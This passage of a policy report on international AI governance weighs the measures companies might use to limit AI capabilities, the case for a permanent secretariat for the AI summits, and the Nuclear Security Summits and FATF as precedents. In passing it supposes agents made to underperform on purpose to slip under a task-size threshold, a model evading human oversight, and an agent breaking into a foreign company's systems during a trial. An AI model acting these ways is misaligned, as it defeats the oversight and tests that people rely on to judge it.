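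This is partly a coordination problem. If both companies want a limit, they gain by choosing the same measure, although a company that relies heavily on one kind of training would prefer a measure that favours it. OpenAI moved first, which is a considerable advantage in laboratory games. Anthropic's reply shows some of this effect, since Kaplan reported his company's results in perplexity even while criticising it.

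But a common measure is useful only if the companies then respect the limit, and each might gain by cheating. A well-known number that is easy to evade would make this worse, because all the companies could report compliance and none could tell whether the others had really slowed down. Kaplan's objection is therefore more serious than a preference for another number. Somewhat obscure tests that are hard to evade might be a better basis for restraint than a simple, familiar number.

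Other yardsticks were available. American legislators had settled on 10^26 training operations, but that figure measures the computing used to train a model, and better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount. The UN panel had reported in July that the size of the software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months. Task size is closer to what worries people, but a company might make its agents perform badly on purpose if a poor result allowed it to continue.

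OpenAI and Anthropic had to start with a measure that one of them had proposed. If the Seoul ministers had delivered their thresholds for severe risk, the companies might have been arguing about how to improve those instead. The proposal shares the basic rule of the Seoul safety commitments, but both companies had adopted that rule before the summit, so OpenAI's leaders may not have taken it from the commitments.

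### Borrowed words and common ones

The forums may have supplied little that the parties used. The presidents drew on nuclear diplomacy and Chinese policy, and OpenAI's leaders drew on their own chief scientist. The OECD principles are more exact about human control and include a passage on overriding or decommissioning a system, but nothing like that passage appears in the public accounts of the Shenzhen talks.

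Defenders could answer that the forums' influence is hard to see because people now take it for granted. In 2019 few heads of government would have discussed losing control of AI. By 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries had accepted in the Bletchley Declaration that advanced models raised "unintended issues of control", and by 2026 politicians and company leaders who disagreed about nearly everything else were all promising to keep humans in charge. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

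The problem with this answer is that it would fit almost any outcome. People worried about machines escaping control long before governments held AI summits, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would have brought the subject to heads of government even without the forums. A better reason to credit the forums would be finding some of their more distinctive ideas in use by people who had no need to adopt them.

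The international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley sorts the dangers of AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. Participants in the Brookings dialogue said that these categories appear in Chinese AI law and influence how the country tracks risks. The participants were anonymous, the published summary gives no clause or date, and China had already endorsed the report's creation. Still, Chinese officials could have used other classifications, so their use of this one is some evidence that the report became a reference point outside the forums. The participants also saw the UN panel and the international report converging on many of the same issues, but the two are not independent, because Yoshua Bengio led the report and co-chairs the panel.

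On this evidence, the forums have done more to give the two governments a common list of dangers than to suggest responses. The older Chinese and nuclear texts are enough to explain the wording of the presidents' agreement.

The incident channel could provide a better test of whether the two governments share a focal point. If an AI agent broke into a foreign company's computers during a safety trial and did no lasting damage, American officials might expect a call from Beijing while Chinese officials considered the incident a domestic matter. The two governments will need a list of what to report and how quickly. The OECD already has a classification of AI incidents, which its supporters are encouraging others to adopt, and California's SB 53 has four categories of its own. If China accepted the OECD's wording, that would be stronger evidence of a shared focal point than any number of statements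 about human control.

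## What a forum can do without permanent staff

The OECD could revise its definition of an AI system and publish companies' reports because its staff worked between members' meetings. The AI summits have no shared staff, and the G7 has none of its own. Many other international forums also operate without their own staff, and a few have lasted for decades.

### Why governments do without a secretariat

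*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) identified centralisation and independence as the key properties of formal organisations. Centralisation means one lasting body handles the members' joint business. Independence means the body can decide some matters without asking each government first. A body that only keeps a list of governments' promises needs centralisation. If it also announces which governments have broken them, it needs independence too, since few governments would authorise criticism of themselves.

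Governments increasingly set up informal intergovernmental organisations, which Vabulas and Snidal (2020) define as bodies that hold recurrent meetings of high-level state representatives but have no treaty and no permanent secretariat. According to Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, the number of these organisations has grown from 27 to more than 140 since 1990, while the number of formal ones has risen only from 320 to 340. A body without permanent staff can still take on large tasks. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* describes how the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies moved from handling crises to dealing continuously with a range of global issues.

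Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that members of these organizations give up less autonomy than members of formal ones, can change course more easily and keep closer control of information. Negotiating also takes less effort when the result is not binding. Informal agreements have similar advantages. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with an informal understanding, part of it secret, because they had no time for a treaty and did not want all the terms known.

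Vabulas and Snidal also see informal bodies as low-risk places to work out focal solutions, which governments can then carry out themselves or pass to a formal organisation. The G7 did the latter in the Hiroshima Process, when it wrote a code of conduct and asked the OECD to follow up on it.

Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that officials in powerful states often favour informal bodies because these let them keep control of their own international activities, and that politicians use them to get round domestic opponents. If he is right, the growing number of informal bodies is poor evidence that they save effort for their members as a whole. The AI summits might lack a secretariat because powerful governments prefer it that way, even if smaller ones would benefit from one.

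*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) applied this literature to AI before the first summit. It describes a trade-off between low initial contracting costs and low transaction costs later. Informal arrangements are quick to set up because negotiators argue less over wording and parliaments need not ratify the result. Formal ones take longer, but they discourage members from reopening the deal and can name someone to interpret vague terms.

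An informal arrangement may be enough for governments if their agreement would enforce itself once they had a focal point, as in coordination problems such as choosing a common template. But Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected breaches of AI rules to be hard to detect, which favours something more formal. They proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation that would begin informally, in a neutral country, and might become more formal once governments had more expertise and agreed on more. Governments have since gained much of the expertise, partly through their AI safety institutes, but they do not agree on much more than they did. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also wanted talks to begin before states adopted conflicting policies that they would find embarrassing to withdraw, but the EU and several American states already have laws of their own.

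Whether permanent staff are worth paying for depends heavily on how much work governments give them. Suppose each agreement in a forum without staff costs its parties 8 units over its lifetime, including monitoring and revision. A secretariat would cut this to 4 but cost 28 units to set up and 3 a year to run. If governments make one agreement a year, the secretariat saves them 4 and costs them 3, so they need 28 years to recover the set-up cost. If they make two a year, it saves them 8 and they recover the set-up cost during the sixth year. On these figures, a forum that produces one declaration a year would struggle to justify a secretariat, especially if the declaration is vague and so needs little monitoring.

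### How formal the AI forums are

The AI summits do not yet qualify even as an informal organisation under Vabulas and Snidal's 2011 criteria, which exclude conference series because attendees are the host's guests rather than members. The G7 qualifies easily because it has fixed members, and its leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, follow well-established routines in preparing each meeting. A G7 government that breaks a promise will face the same six partners the following year. The host of an AI summit decides who comes, so the governments that best remember a promise may be absent when it falls due.

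A conference series can develop into an informal organisation as it gains structure. The AI summits took a small step in this direction in 2026, when governments announced hosts for both 2027 and 2028.

In their study of WAICO, Guey and colleagues compared 15 AI institutions and texts and scored how formal each one was. They gave one point for each of five features: a published charter, a secretariat, its own budget, voting rules and a clear list of members.

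| Score out of 5 | Institution or text |
|---|---|
| 5 | EU AI Act |
| 4 | OECD principles; Global Partnership on AI; Council of Europe convention |
| 3 | Hiroshima Process; UNESCO recommendation; UN dialogue and scientific panel; network of AI safety institutes |
| 2 | Bletchley summit; Seoul summit; ASEAN guide; African Union strategy |
| 1 | WAICO, as proposed; China's Global AI Governance Initiative; BRICS statement |

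The scores are useful only for rough comparisons. A charter counts for as much as a secretariat, so two institutions with the same score may differ in whether they have staff. Guey and colleagues publish the totals without showing which features earned the points, so some are hard to interpret. For example, the Hiroshima Process has no secretariat of its own, and its score of 3 may partly reflect the OECD's help. Guey and colleagues did not score the Paris and New Delhi summits.

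WAICO's score went out of date within weeks. In July 2026, governments signed a founding agreement that serves as a charter, names the members and provides for a secretariat, so WAICO would now score at least 3 on paper. But in November WAICO was still being set up and its secretariat existed only in the treaty, so it could not yet do routine work such as answering letters.

### Jobs for one meeting and jobs for all year

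A forum can do some jobs in one good meeting or a few months of preparation for it, but others start only after the meeting ends.

| Job | Does it need continuous staff? | Why | In the AI forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | No | A host government can send the invitations | Four governments have taken the lead in turn |
| Drafting | No | Officials can work on a text for a few months and then return to other duties | France and India ran a working group for seven months before Paris |
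| Publishing a reference text | Not for the first version, but revisions need someone to look after the text | Users have to know which version is current | The OECD has revised its definition and principles |
| Keeping records | Yes, though one or two people may be enough | A host's team breaks up after the event | The summits rely on each host |
| Tracking promises | Yes | Promises fall due after the host has moved on | A non-profit has offered to do this for the summits |
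| Comparing reports | Yes | New reports arrive every year, and readers need a consistent method | The OECD does this for the Hiroshima code |
| Interpreting disputed terms | Yes, with some independence | Disputes can arise at any time, and both sides must trust the answer | The OECD explains its definition but cannot rule on disputes |

*Soft Pooling* (2024), a study of how informal organisations make decisions, distinguishes pooling authority from delegating it. States pool authority when they make decisions together, and delegate it when they authorise an international body to act. Informal forums let governments pool decisions without delegating anything or taking on legal obligations. This is enough to convene a summit and agree a declaration. Tracking whether governments keep their promises requires at least a little delegation, such as asking a clerk to write to them once a year.

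Moravcsik found that governments rarely need international officials to help them bargain. A forum may still need permanent staff, because the strongest case for a secretariat is based on the work that follows an agreement.

Vabulas and Snidal use English football as an example of how long the work of maintaining common rules can last. By 1863, a group of London clubs had written common rules in only a handful of meetings. But they continued to argue with clubs in Sheffield, and the Football Association kept meeting to adjust the rules as the game spread. AI definitions need similar maintenance, which the OECD can provide but a summit host cannot once its event is over.

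Interpretation is the job AI forums are least able to do. If two governments disagree about whether an expert system counts as AI, they can read the OECD's explanations of its definition, but neither has to accept them. The disagreement matters little while governments use the definition only as a common vocabulary, but it would matter a great deal in an agreement to report dangerous incidents or limit certain models, because a government could escape an obligation by reading a word narrowly.

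A forum should also need more staff as it grows. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, argue that cooperation has higher transaction costs in larger and broader organisations, and that states deal with these costs by delegating work to international officials. The AI summits grew from 29 endorsers and one main subject at Bletchley to 92 endorsers and seven pillars in New Delhi without delegating anything. The hosts managed by asking governments for less. Politics would probably have weakened the texts in any case, but an undemanding declaration is also the easiest kind to manage without staff, since nobody needs to follow it up.

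### The thresholds promised at Seoul

The Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds is the clearest example of a commitment made under one host that had to be carried out under the next. Their statement gave examples of what might cross a threshold, including a model that significantly helped non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. Governments planned to develop proposals with companies, researchers and civil society, and to discuss them before the Paris summit. The statement did not make any government or organisation responsible for writing a first draft.

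The network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 and agreed on general principles for assessing the risks of advanced systems, but it did not set thresholds. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text addressed thresholds. The Swiss government's two priorities for Geneva, innovation and trustworthy use, are broad enough to include thresholds but do not mention them.

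The promise also had to pass between two sets of hosts with no country in common. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, so it could continue work it had begun at Bletchley, and India co-chaired the Paris summit before holding its own. But neither Britain nor South Korea was a host in Paris, where the thresholds were due. With so few summits, this may be a coincidence, although it is what one would expect if only a host's staff feel responsible for its promises.

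A secretariat could have written the first draft, collected comments and put the item on the Paris agenda, but it could not have made the French organisers take catastrophic risks more seriously or persuaded the new American administration to accept limits. To agree on when a model gives too much help with a biological weapon, governments would also have had to discuss how such weapons are made and what their own tests had found, which many would prefer to keep secret. And China had not signed the Seoul statement. Permanent staff would therefore probably not have produced agreed thresholds by February 2025, but they might have made governments openly abandon the promise or set a new date instead of letting it lapse.

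### Borrowed staff

A forum can get work done between meetings without employing its own staff. Vabulas and Snidal point out that the GATT operated for 47 years without its own secretariat, using one that governments had planned for the International Trade Organization, which was never created. The Alliance of Small Island States, a group that negotiates on climate change, works from the UN offices of whichever country holds the chair.

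The Hiroshima Process relies on OECD staff in a similar way, which has let the work continue when leaders' attention moved elsewhere. Version 2.0 of the reporting framework came out in May 2026, less than three weeks before the Évian summit. The G7 leaders' texts from the summit did not mention the process, but version 2.0 has drawn more reports than the first version.

The questionnaire continued despite leaders' silence, which is good evidence that borrowed staff can keep a project going. But it gave leaders nothing they felt they needed to mention, and staff can publish reports on schedule for years without any government using them. The OECD's involvement also tied participation to its own membership, so companies from some countries in the Friends Group cannot take part.

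The International AI Safety Report, the scientific review commissioned at Bletchley, has had the most continuity of the summits' achievements, and it also relies on borrowed staff. The British government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) provides the secretariat, and continued to do so after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full report before Paris and the second before New Delhi. The project has therefore continued through three changes of host, whereas the thresholds lapsed after the first.

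The comparison makes secretariats look somewhat more useful than they are, because the scientific report was easier to produce than the thresholds. The report's independent writers had full discretion over its content and could simply describe disagreements, whereas the thresholds needed governments' consent. A national secretariat also depends on one government's budget and goodwill, and Britain could withdraw both. Still, British staffing did not stop about 30 countries, including China, from nominating members of the advisory panel for the first full report.

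Partnership on AI, the non-profit that has undertaken to track summit commitments, also planned regular video calls from spring 2026 in which its partners would share knowledge and prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. The calls are an inexpensive way to pass on experience from one summit to the next. But the organisation has no authority to ask governments for evidence, and the hosts are free to ignore its advice.

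Even the Basel banking committee, an encouraging parallel for AI, is not purely informal. Vabulas and Snidal note that it has a permanent secretariat and carries out research. Banking regulators could look to Basel for a reference text partly because it had staff to maintain one.

### Preparing for Geneva

A new team is organising the Geneva summit, as was the case for each earlier summit. Switzerland's department for environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations, with help from the foreign and economics ministries. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that Fabiola Gianotti, the Swiss government's delegate for the summit, directs the work overall. Her job is to shape the summit's themes, attract senior participants and encourage initiatives that might come out of it.

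The government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs. Sponsors may contribute but may not influence the summit's strategy, official agenda or political results. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said in September that the event would succeed despite its rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

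The organisers took some time to settle the basics. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes an online meeting before July 2026 at which Swiss officials said that the format, date and scope were still open. The government announced its strategy on 12 August, nearly six months after the New Delhi summit and ten months before its own summit. Any host needs time to decide what it wants from a summit, but a permanent team could have supplied a list of unfinished business and contacts in each government on the first day.

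Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications has announced a "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations before the summit that is open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. If officials use these to negotiate specific proposals, the Geneva summit could produce a more demanding text than New Delhi did, but the events could equally end up being mostly panel discussions.

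The next handover should be easier. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit before hosting in 2028, according to SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition*. Emirati officials will know what governments promised in Geneva and have a year to act on it. But they will have less reason to follow up on promises they find inconvenient, since nobody outside the host team will have the job of reminding them.

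### The Oxford proposal for a small team

In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues published a policy memo through the University of Oxford comparing three ways to support the summits.

| Model | Who does the work | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light coordination | The host, perhaps with a small working group | Cheap and quick to adapt | Uneven records, and knowledge may disappear when the host changes |
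| Hybrid | A core team that stays for several summits, alongside the host's own staff | Some institutional memory, with room to grow | Needs regular funding and coordination |
| Formal secretariat | An independent, permanent body | The most continuity and expertise, and a neutral place to track promises | Expensive, slow to negotiate and less flexible |

The G7 and G20 use light coordination. In the G20, the past, present and next hosts work together in a "troika", which lets them pass on knowledge without permanent staff. Velasco and colleagues recommended a hybrid model for the AI summits, in which a small core team would keep records and maintain basic operations while the host kept considerable freedom over the agenda and guest list. Governments could give the team more staff and duties if the summits grew.

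The memo also proposed that a core group of leading AI countries oversee work on the most capable systems and agree a plan covering several years. The group would choose hosts two years ahead, and officials would hold technical meetings between the annual summits. Its provisional members were the EU and 15 countries, including the United States and China. Only members could bid to host, which would have ruled out Switzerland, although the memo also recommended neutral venues.

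Governments typically create an organisation by treaty, and its secretariat then arranges the summits, as happens with the UN climate conferences. The proposal reverses this order, since the AI summits came first and governments would be adding an organisation to an event they already attend. They could try things out before paying for them, but governments that joined a loose series of meetings would later have to negotiate about money, membership and control.

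In an update published eighteen months later, in July 2026, Velasco and colleagues found that the summit series still relied on "host-driven agendas, and an ad hoc secretariat", and argued that this limited its long-term effect on policy. They again called for a more durable secretariat and for technical meetings between summits.

Supporters of a secretariat are probably right that too little carries over from one summit to the next, as the Seoul thresholds suggest. It is harder to show that a secretariat would have increased the summits' effect on policy, because they have never had one and no similar series offers a direct comparison. Governments have also had two summits at which to adopt the proposal and have not done so. Perhaps nobody was willing to organise it, which would itself be a transaction-cost problem. Or perhaps the most important governments like the present arrangement,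 as Roger's account would predict.

### The case against a secretariat

A core team would be cheap by the standards of international organisations, though opponents could still object to the cost. Vabulas and Snidal found in 2011 that one Atlantic fisheries organisation had a permanent secretariat of nine full-time staff. Suppose an AI team had ten people at a full cost of €180,000 each, or €1.8 million a year. If the EU and the 90 countries on the New Delhi list each paid the €20,000 a year that the Global Partnership on AI charges new members, they would raise €1.82 million. Some poorer countries might refuse, but a few rich ones could easily make up the difference. Negotiating where to put the team, what it may do and whom to hire would be a larger burden, and it would fall to officials who already have a crowded calendar.

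A more serious objection to a permanent secretariat is that it could make the summits rigid. A secretariat created straight after Bletchley would have had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. France might then have found it harder to add jobs and culture to the agenda, and India harder to organise a summit around development. Velasco and colleagues would regard some of this rigidity as useful, because they want the series to keep its focus on advanced systems, but it would give governments that care more about access to AI a reason to stay away. As a compromise, Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks, with the core group controlling one agenda and the host controlling the other. However, leaders may then give most of their time to the more pleasant agenda.

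A secretariat could also weaken the host's commitment. A government that can choose the theme and guests, and use the event to attract investment, has strong reasons to send its best officials and involve its leader. Velasco and colleagues concede that the flexible format helped secure this attention and that standardised procedures could reduce it. A permanent team might leave the host with the bills and security arrangements but less of the credit. Vabulas and Snidal describe the opposite danger when hosting rotates, since each new host tends to demand more discretion over the agenda.

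Permanent staff may also develop aims of their own, such as a larger budget or a wider mandate. Governments can limit this risk by rotating the secretariat or keeping it temporary, but they then lose some of the continuity they wanted.

Distrust may be the hardest objection to overcome. The OECD is the obvious organisation to supply staff, as it already does for the Hiroshima Process and the Global Partnership on AI. But China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all on the memo's provisional list for the core group, are not members. They would have to let an organisation they do not control keep the records and judge whether they had fulfilled their promises. Velasco and colleagues mention this problem and note that the OECD's support for the G20 has been controversial. WAICO's planned secretariat in Shanghai would pose the same problem for Washington. The UN includes all these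 countries, but the American delegate in New Delhi rejected any international mandate to govern AI.

Governments might more easily accept a team of officials from the past, present and next hosts. For Geneva, these would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, none of them formal allies of either leading AI power. The team could begin with narrow duties, such as keeping papers, listing each promise with its deadline, and asking governments what they had done. It would have too little independence to settle a dispute over wording or say publicly that a major power had broken its word. It could leave a blank beside the name of any government that did not reply, but some governments might object even to that, because a public list of promises makes it easier to hold them to what they signed.

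## Two precedents: the Nuclear Security Summits and the Financial Action Task Force

Velasco and colleagues want a more formal structure for the AI summits. Two older processes that also began without a treaty give some idea of what this might achieve. The Nuclear Security Summits never had a secretariat and ended after four meetings. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has a small secretariat and is still running after 37 years.

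### Four summits without shared staff

In 2009 President Barack Obama called for a worldwide effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Terrorists would find it very hard to make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so the best defence is to guard or remove existing stocks. Leaders met for Nuclear Security Summits in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

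Laura Holgate, who led the preparations at the White House, recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that her team invited about 50 countries, which together held more than 98 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. They met outside the United Nations partly to avoid its negotiating procedures. Each leader appointed a sherpa to prepare the summit. Before the first summit, the sherpas met three times and their deputies, the sous-sherpas, met more often, according to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit. The sherpas spent much of their time on speaking order, seating and the size of delegations. The deputies worked on the joint communiqué, each country's pledges and a common understanding of the threat.

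The United States did much of what a secretariat would have done. Its embassies pressed governments for pledges, and its officials offered technical help. It could also offer money, which few secretariats can. Ukraine, for example, agreed to give up its highly enriched uranium, and the United States promised assistance expected to exceed $60 million, including a new research facility. Keohane's theory allows for such compensation, but a host needs a large budget to provide it.

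Holgate's account also makes it harder to credit the summits with lowering transaction costs. She writes that experts already knew how to secure nuclear material, but that governments lacked the political will to make difficult and expensive decisions. In the terms used earlier, the main obstacle was unwillingness, which the summits addressed through leaders' attention, American pressure and American money.

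### House gifts and gift baskets

The communiqués needed everyone's consent, and drafters filled them with phrases such as "as appropriate". Governments made their firmer promises separately. A "house gift" was one country's pledge to do something specific, such as ratify a treaty or return uranium to its supplier. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, known as "gift baskets", on subjects such as smuggling and theft by insiders.

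Gift baskets reduced negotiation costs because a willing group could make a commitment without winning over the countries that objected. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* reports that many attendees thought the most substantive commitments came from gift baskets. In one, 36 countries promised to write into their national rules the main security guidelines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency. The guidelines were voluntary, but a country that kept this promise made them binding at home. China and India joined the commitment in 2016.

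Two American non-profits, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, tracked the pledges from 2010. After one year they judged about 60 per cent of them complete, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015), which helped pay for the work. Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, put the figure at about 80 per cent a year later. The White House published the host government's own count in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016).

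| Who counted | Date of count | Pledges covered | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two non-profits | April 2011 | National pledges from 2010 | About 60% |
| The two non-profits | February 2012 | More than 60 national pledges from 2010 | About 80% |
| The White House | March 2016 | More than 260 national pledges from the first three summits | Over 75% |

These rates are high for voluntary promises, but the summits did not cause all of the compliance. Cann and colleagues credited Britain with keeping a pledge to ratify a treaty on nuclear terrorism, although Britain had ratified it in September 2009, seven months before the first summit. Chile's uranium had also left the country before leaders met. The approaching summit may have hurried that shipment, but Britain's ratification came too early for the summit to have hurried it.

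A country could also keep its pledge and achieve little. The United States and Russia promised to sign a protocol on disposing of 34 tonnes of plutonium each, and signed it at the 2010 summit. The trackers recorded the promise as fulfilled, but Russia suspended the underlying agreement in October 2016.

Nobody calculated a completion rate for everything governments promised. Cann and colleagues left out the communiqué because its wording was too vague and heavily qualified to track. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counted more than 935 commitments by 53 countries over the four summits, using national progress reports as its main source. It listed which countries had joined each gift basket but not how far each had carried it out. Governments had rejected a common reporting form before the 2012 summit, so each decided what to put in its progress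 report. By contrast, the Hiroshima reporting framework uses the same questions for every company.

The summits still produced results that do not depend on anyone's report. According to the White House, governments removed or diluted material from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for over 150 nuclear weapons. In May 2016, an amendment came into force that extended the main treaty on protecting nuclear material to domestic storage and use. Ratifications had at least quadrupled since 2009.

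### After the last summit

Leaders ended the summit series in 2016 and handed its work to five existing bodies, including the UN, the IAEA and Interpol, with an action plan for each. According to the White House's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action to Strengthen Global Nuclear Security Architecture*, they also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group to keep the sherpas' network together, and its senior officials were to meet at least once a year.

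Follow-up soon weakened. Less than two years after the final summit, Holgate observed in the report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. The Contact Group struggled to keep senior officials involved and became dormant during the pandemic, according to Neakrase (2026) in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*. Governments had opened 11 joint pledges to other countries as IAEA circulars, but most of these were also dormant by 2025, according to Holgate (2025) in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*. Neakrase counts three that still produce results, on insider threats, transport and reducing the use of highly enriched uranium. One or two governments still organise the work on each.

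Fifteen countries eliminated their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material during the summit years, but only two have done so since. Some decline was to be expected, since governments had already dealt with the easier cases. Politics also contributed. The United States and Russia could no longer jointly lead the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, one of the five bodies, so its work stopped. Another, the Global Partnership, turned to chemical and biological threats.

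A permanent secretariat might have kept the Contact Group meeting and reminded officials of their promises, but it might not have been enough to maintain the summits' momentum. The IAEA has permanent staff, and its nuclear security conferences lost momentum too. American diplomats tried to bring the summits' practice of making pledges to the 2016 conference, with little success. In 2024, ministers failed for the first time to agree on a declaration. Holgate found that most of the countries blocking progress in 2016 had been active in the summits. Without their leaders in the room, their diplomats returned to old arguments about funding, disarmament and military material.

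### How the FATF's rules spread

G7 leaders created the FATF at their Paris summit in 1989 as a temporary task force with 16 members. Within a year it had written forty recommendations, in which it asked governments to criminalize money laundering and to require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The recommendations are not a treaty. The FATF operated under fixed-term mandates until 2019, when ministers made its mandate open-ended.

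By the end of 2023, FATF had 40 members: two regional organisations and 38 countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership it had suspended. Nine regional bodies, which have their own members, extend its standards much further. According to FATF's *Supporting the Global Network to strengthen the fight against illicit finance* (2025), more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to one set of standards and one system of evaluation. About four-fifths of them are not FATF members.

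Many countries accepted the rules under pressure. In 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative, none of them members. Russia, which was on the list, changed its laws, was removed in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003. Regional bodies have made the arrangement look less like an order from rich countries, but non-members have had limited influence over the text of the rules. The FATF did not give the chairs of the regional bodies a standing advisory group until June 2026 (FATF, 2026).

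FATF members check each other through mutual evaluations. Experts from other governments visit a country to see how its officials and banks apply its laws. They assess whether the laws meet the FATF's standards and how well the system protects the financial sector in practice (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2025). All the members then discuss and adopt the report at a plenary meeting, and the FATF publishes it after a further check for quality and consistency. The country receives a list of reforms to complete within three years. Rich members also undergo these evaluations. In the first half of 2026, the plenary adopted reports on Austria, Canada, Italy, Singapore and Türkiye.

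A favorable FATF report does not prove that a country has less money laundering, because laundering is hidden and hard to measure. The FATF has said that its new round of evaluations will put more emphasis on effectiveness, which suggests that governments had found it easier to pass the right laws than to make them work.

### What a listing does

The FATF keeps two lists, usually called grey and black. A grey-listed country has serious weaknesses but has made a high-level political commitment to correct them by agreed dates. The FATF reviews the country's progress and sends a team to visit before taking it off the list. In October 2026 Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco came off the grey list, and Vietnam received a warning about its slow progress, according to *International cooperation*, a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA.

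The FATF asks all governments to require extra checks on transactions with blacklisted countries and, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures. The blacklist consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and the FATF calls for countermeasures against the first two.

The FATF cannot fine a country or close a bank, so a listing takes effect through the decisions of regulators and banks. When the plenary updates the list, each national regulator informs its banks, which adjust how they treat customers and payments from the listed country. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports, for instance, that after the October meeting the US Treasury's financial crimes office told American institutions to consider the changes when reviewing their policies. A bank may then ask for more documents, delay a transfer, or refuse or close an account. Governments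 reform to spare their own banks and businesses these problems.

This power has political limits. AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year* noted that Ukraine planned to push for Russia to be black-listed at a June plenary, apparently in 2023. More than three years later, Russia is still suspended but not black-listed.

AML Intelligence also reports that the FATF has an annual budget of €12.9 million, of which €9.35 million was spent on salaries, and a staff of 71, including officials on loan, based at the OECD in Paris. The staff is about seven times the size of the ten-person team imagined earlier for the AI summits, but that is still only one person for every three jurisdictions in the network. The budget comes to about €64,000 per jurisdiction. The secretariat is affordable largely because it organises work that others do. Governments supply most of the evaluators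 and the regional bodies have their own staff, so the budget understates the full cost.

### What the two processes saved

| | Nuclear Security Summits | FATF |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | A new communiqué each time, with separate pledges by willing countries | One standing text, which members revise in parts |
| Monitoring | Self-reports, checked by the host and non-profits | Peer evaluation, published reports and follow-up visits |
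| Focal text | Mostly the IAEA's existing guidelines | The FATF's own recommendations and lists |

First promises were easier to obtain at the summits than through the FATF, because governments could act in small groups and each country could choose a pledge that suited it. The FATF makes later changes easier. In June 2026, for example, members amended one recommendation to make sure sanctions did not block humanitarian aid, without renegotiating the others. Non-members also avoid the work of drafting their own standard, but they have less say in the FATF's.

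The FATF's monitoring is much better than that of the nuclear summits. A bank in Singapore can check Bulgaria's controls in a published evaluation instead of commissioning its own. The nuclear trackers did useful work with very little money, but they had to rely on public documents about a subject that governments keep secret. They could find out that a country had opened a training centre, but not whether its guards had improved.

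The FATF's recommendations meet some of the tests for a focal text. Governments that did not write them have copied them into law, knowing that foreign banks and regulators will use the same standard. But much of the agreement comes from pressure, so Krasner's account of power explains the spread among weaker countries better than Schelling's river example does. The FATF's lists of risky countries are closer to a true focal point. Regulators could each draw up their own, and some do, but a warning has more effect when banks everywhere act on it at the same time.

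The nuclear summits achieved something similar when the 36 countries in the gift basket on guidelines promised to use rules the IAEA had already published instead of writing new ones. AI summit hosts could copy this fairly easily by inviting willing governments to accept the OECD's reporting form in place of their own, without needing 90 countries to sign a declaration.

The FATF has both a secretariat and a penalty that governments fear. The summits had neither, so the secretariat alone may not explain why the FATF survived and the summits declined. The IAEA had staff but no comparable penalty for poor nuclear security, and follow-up there faded too. Staff seem to be necessary for evaluating 200 jurisdictions year after year, but the threat of listing gives governments a reason to act on the results.

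### Why AI is a harder case

The nuclear summits dealt with material that inspectors can weigh. Once a country has shipped out its last highly enriched uranium, it cannot easily get more, so the pledge stays fulfilled whoever wins the next election. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file. A company could delete one copy and keep another, and to verify the deletion a government would have to search everywhere a copy might be. Officials can count chips, but the count is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

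Even in the nuclear case, governments chose which material to count. The White House estimated the world's stock of weapons-usable material at roughly 2,000 tonnes. The material removed or diluted was enough for 150 weapons. At the IAEA's measure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per weapon, that is about four tonnes, or 0.2 per cent of the stock. The summits made most progress on civilian material, while the nuclear powers shared little about the much larger stocks in their military programmes. An AI process could follow the same pattern, with many promises from countries that have no advanced developers and few from the two countries that matter most.

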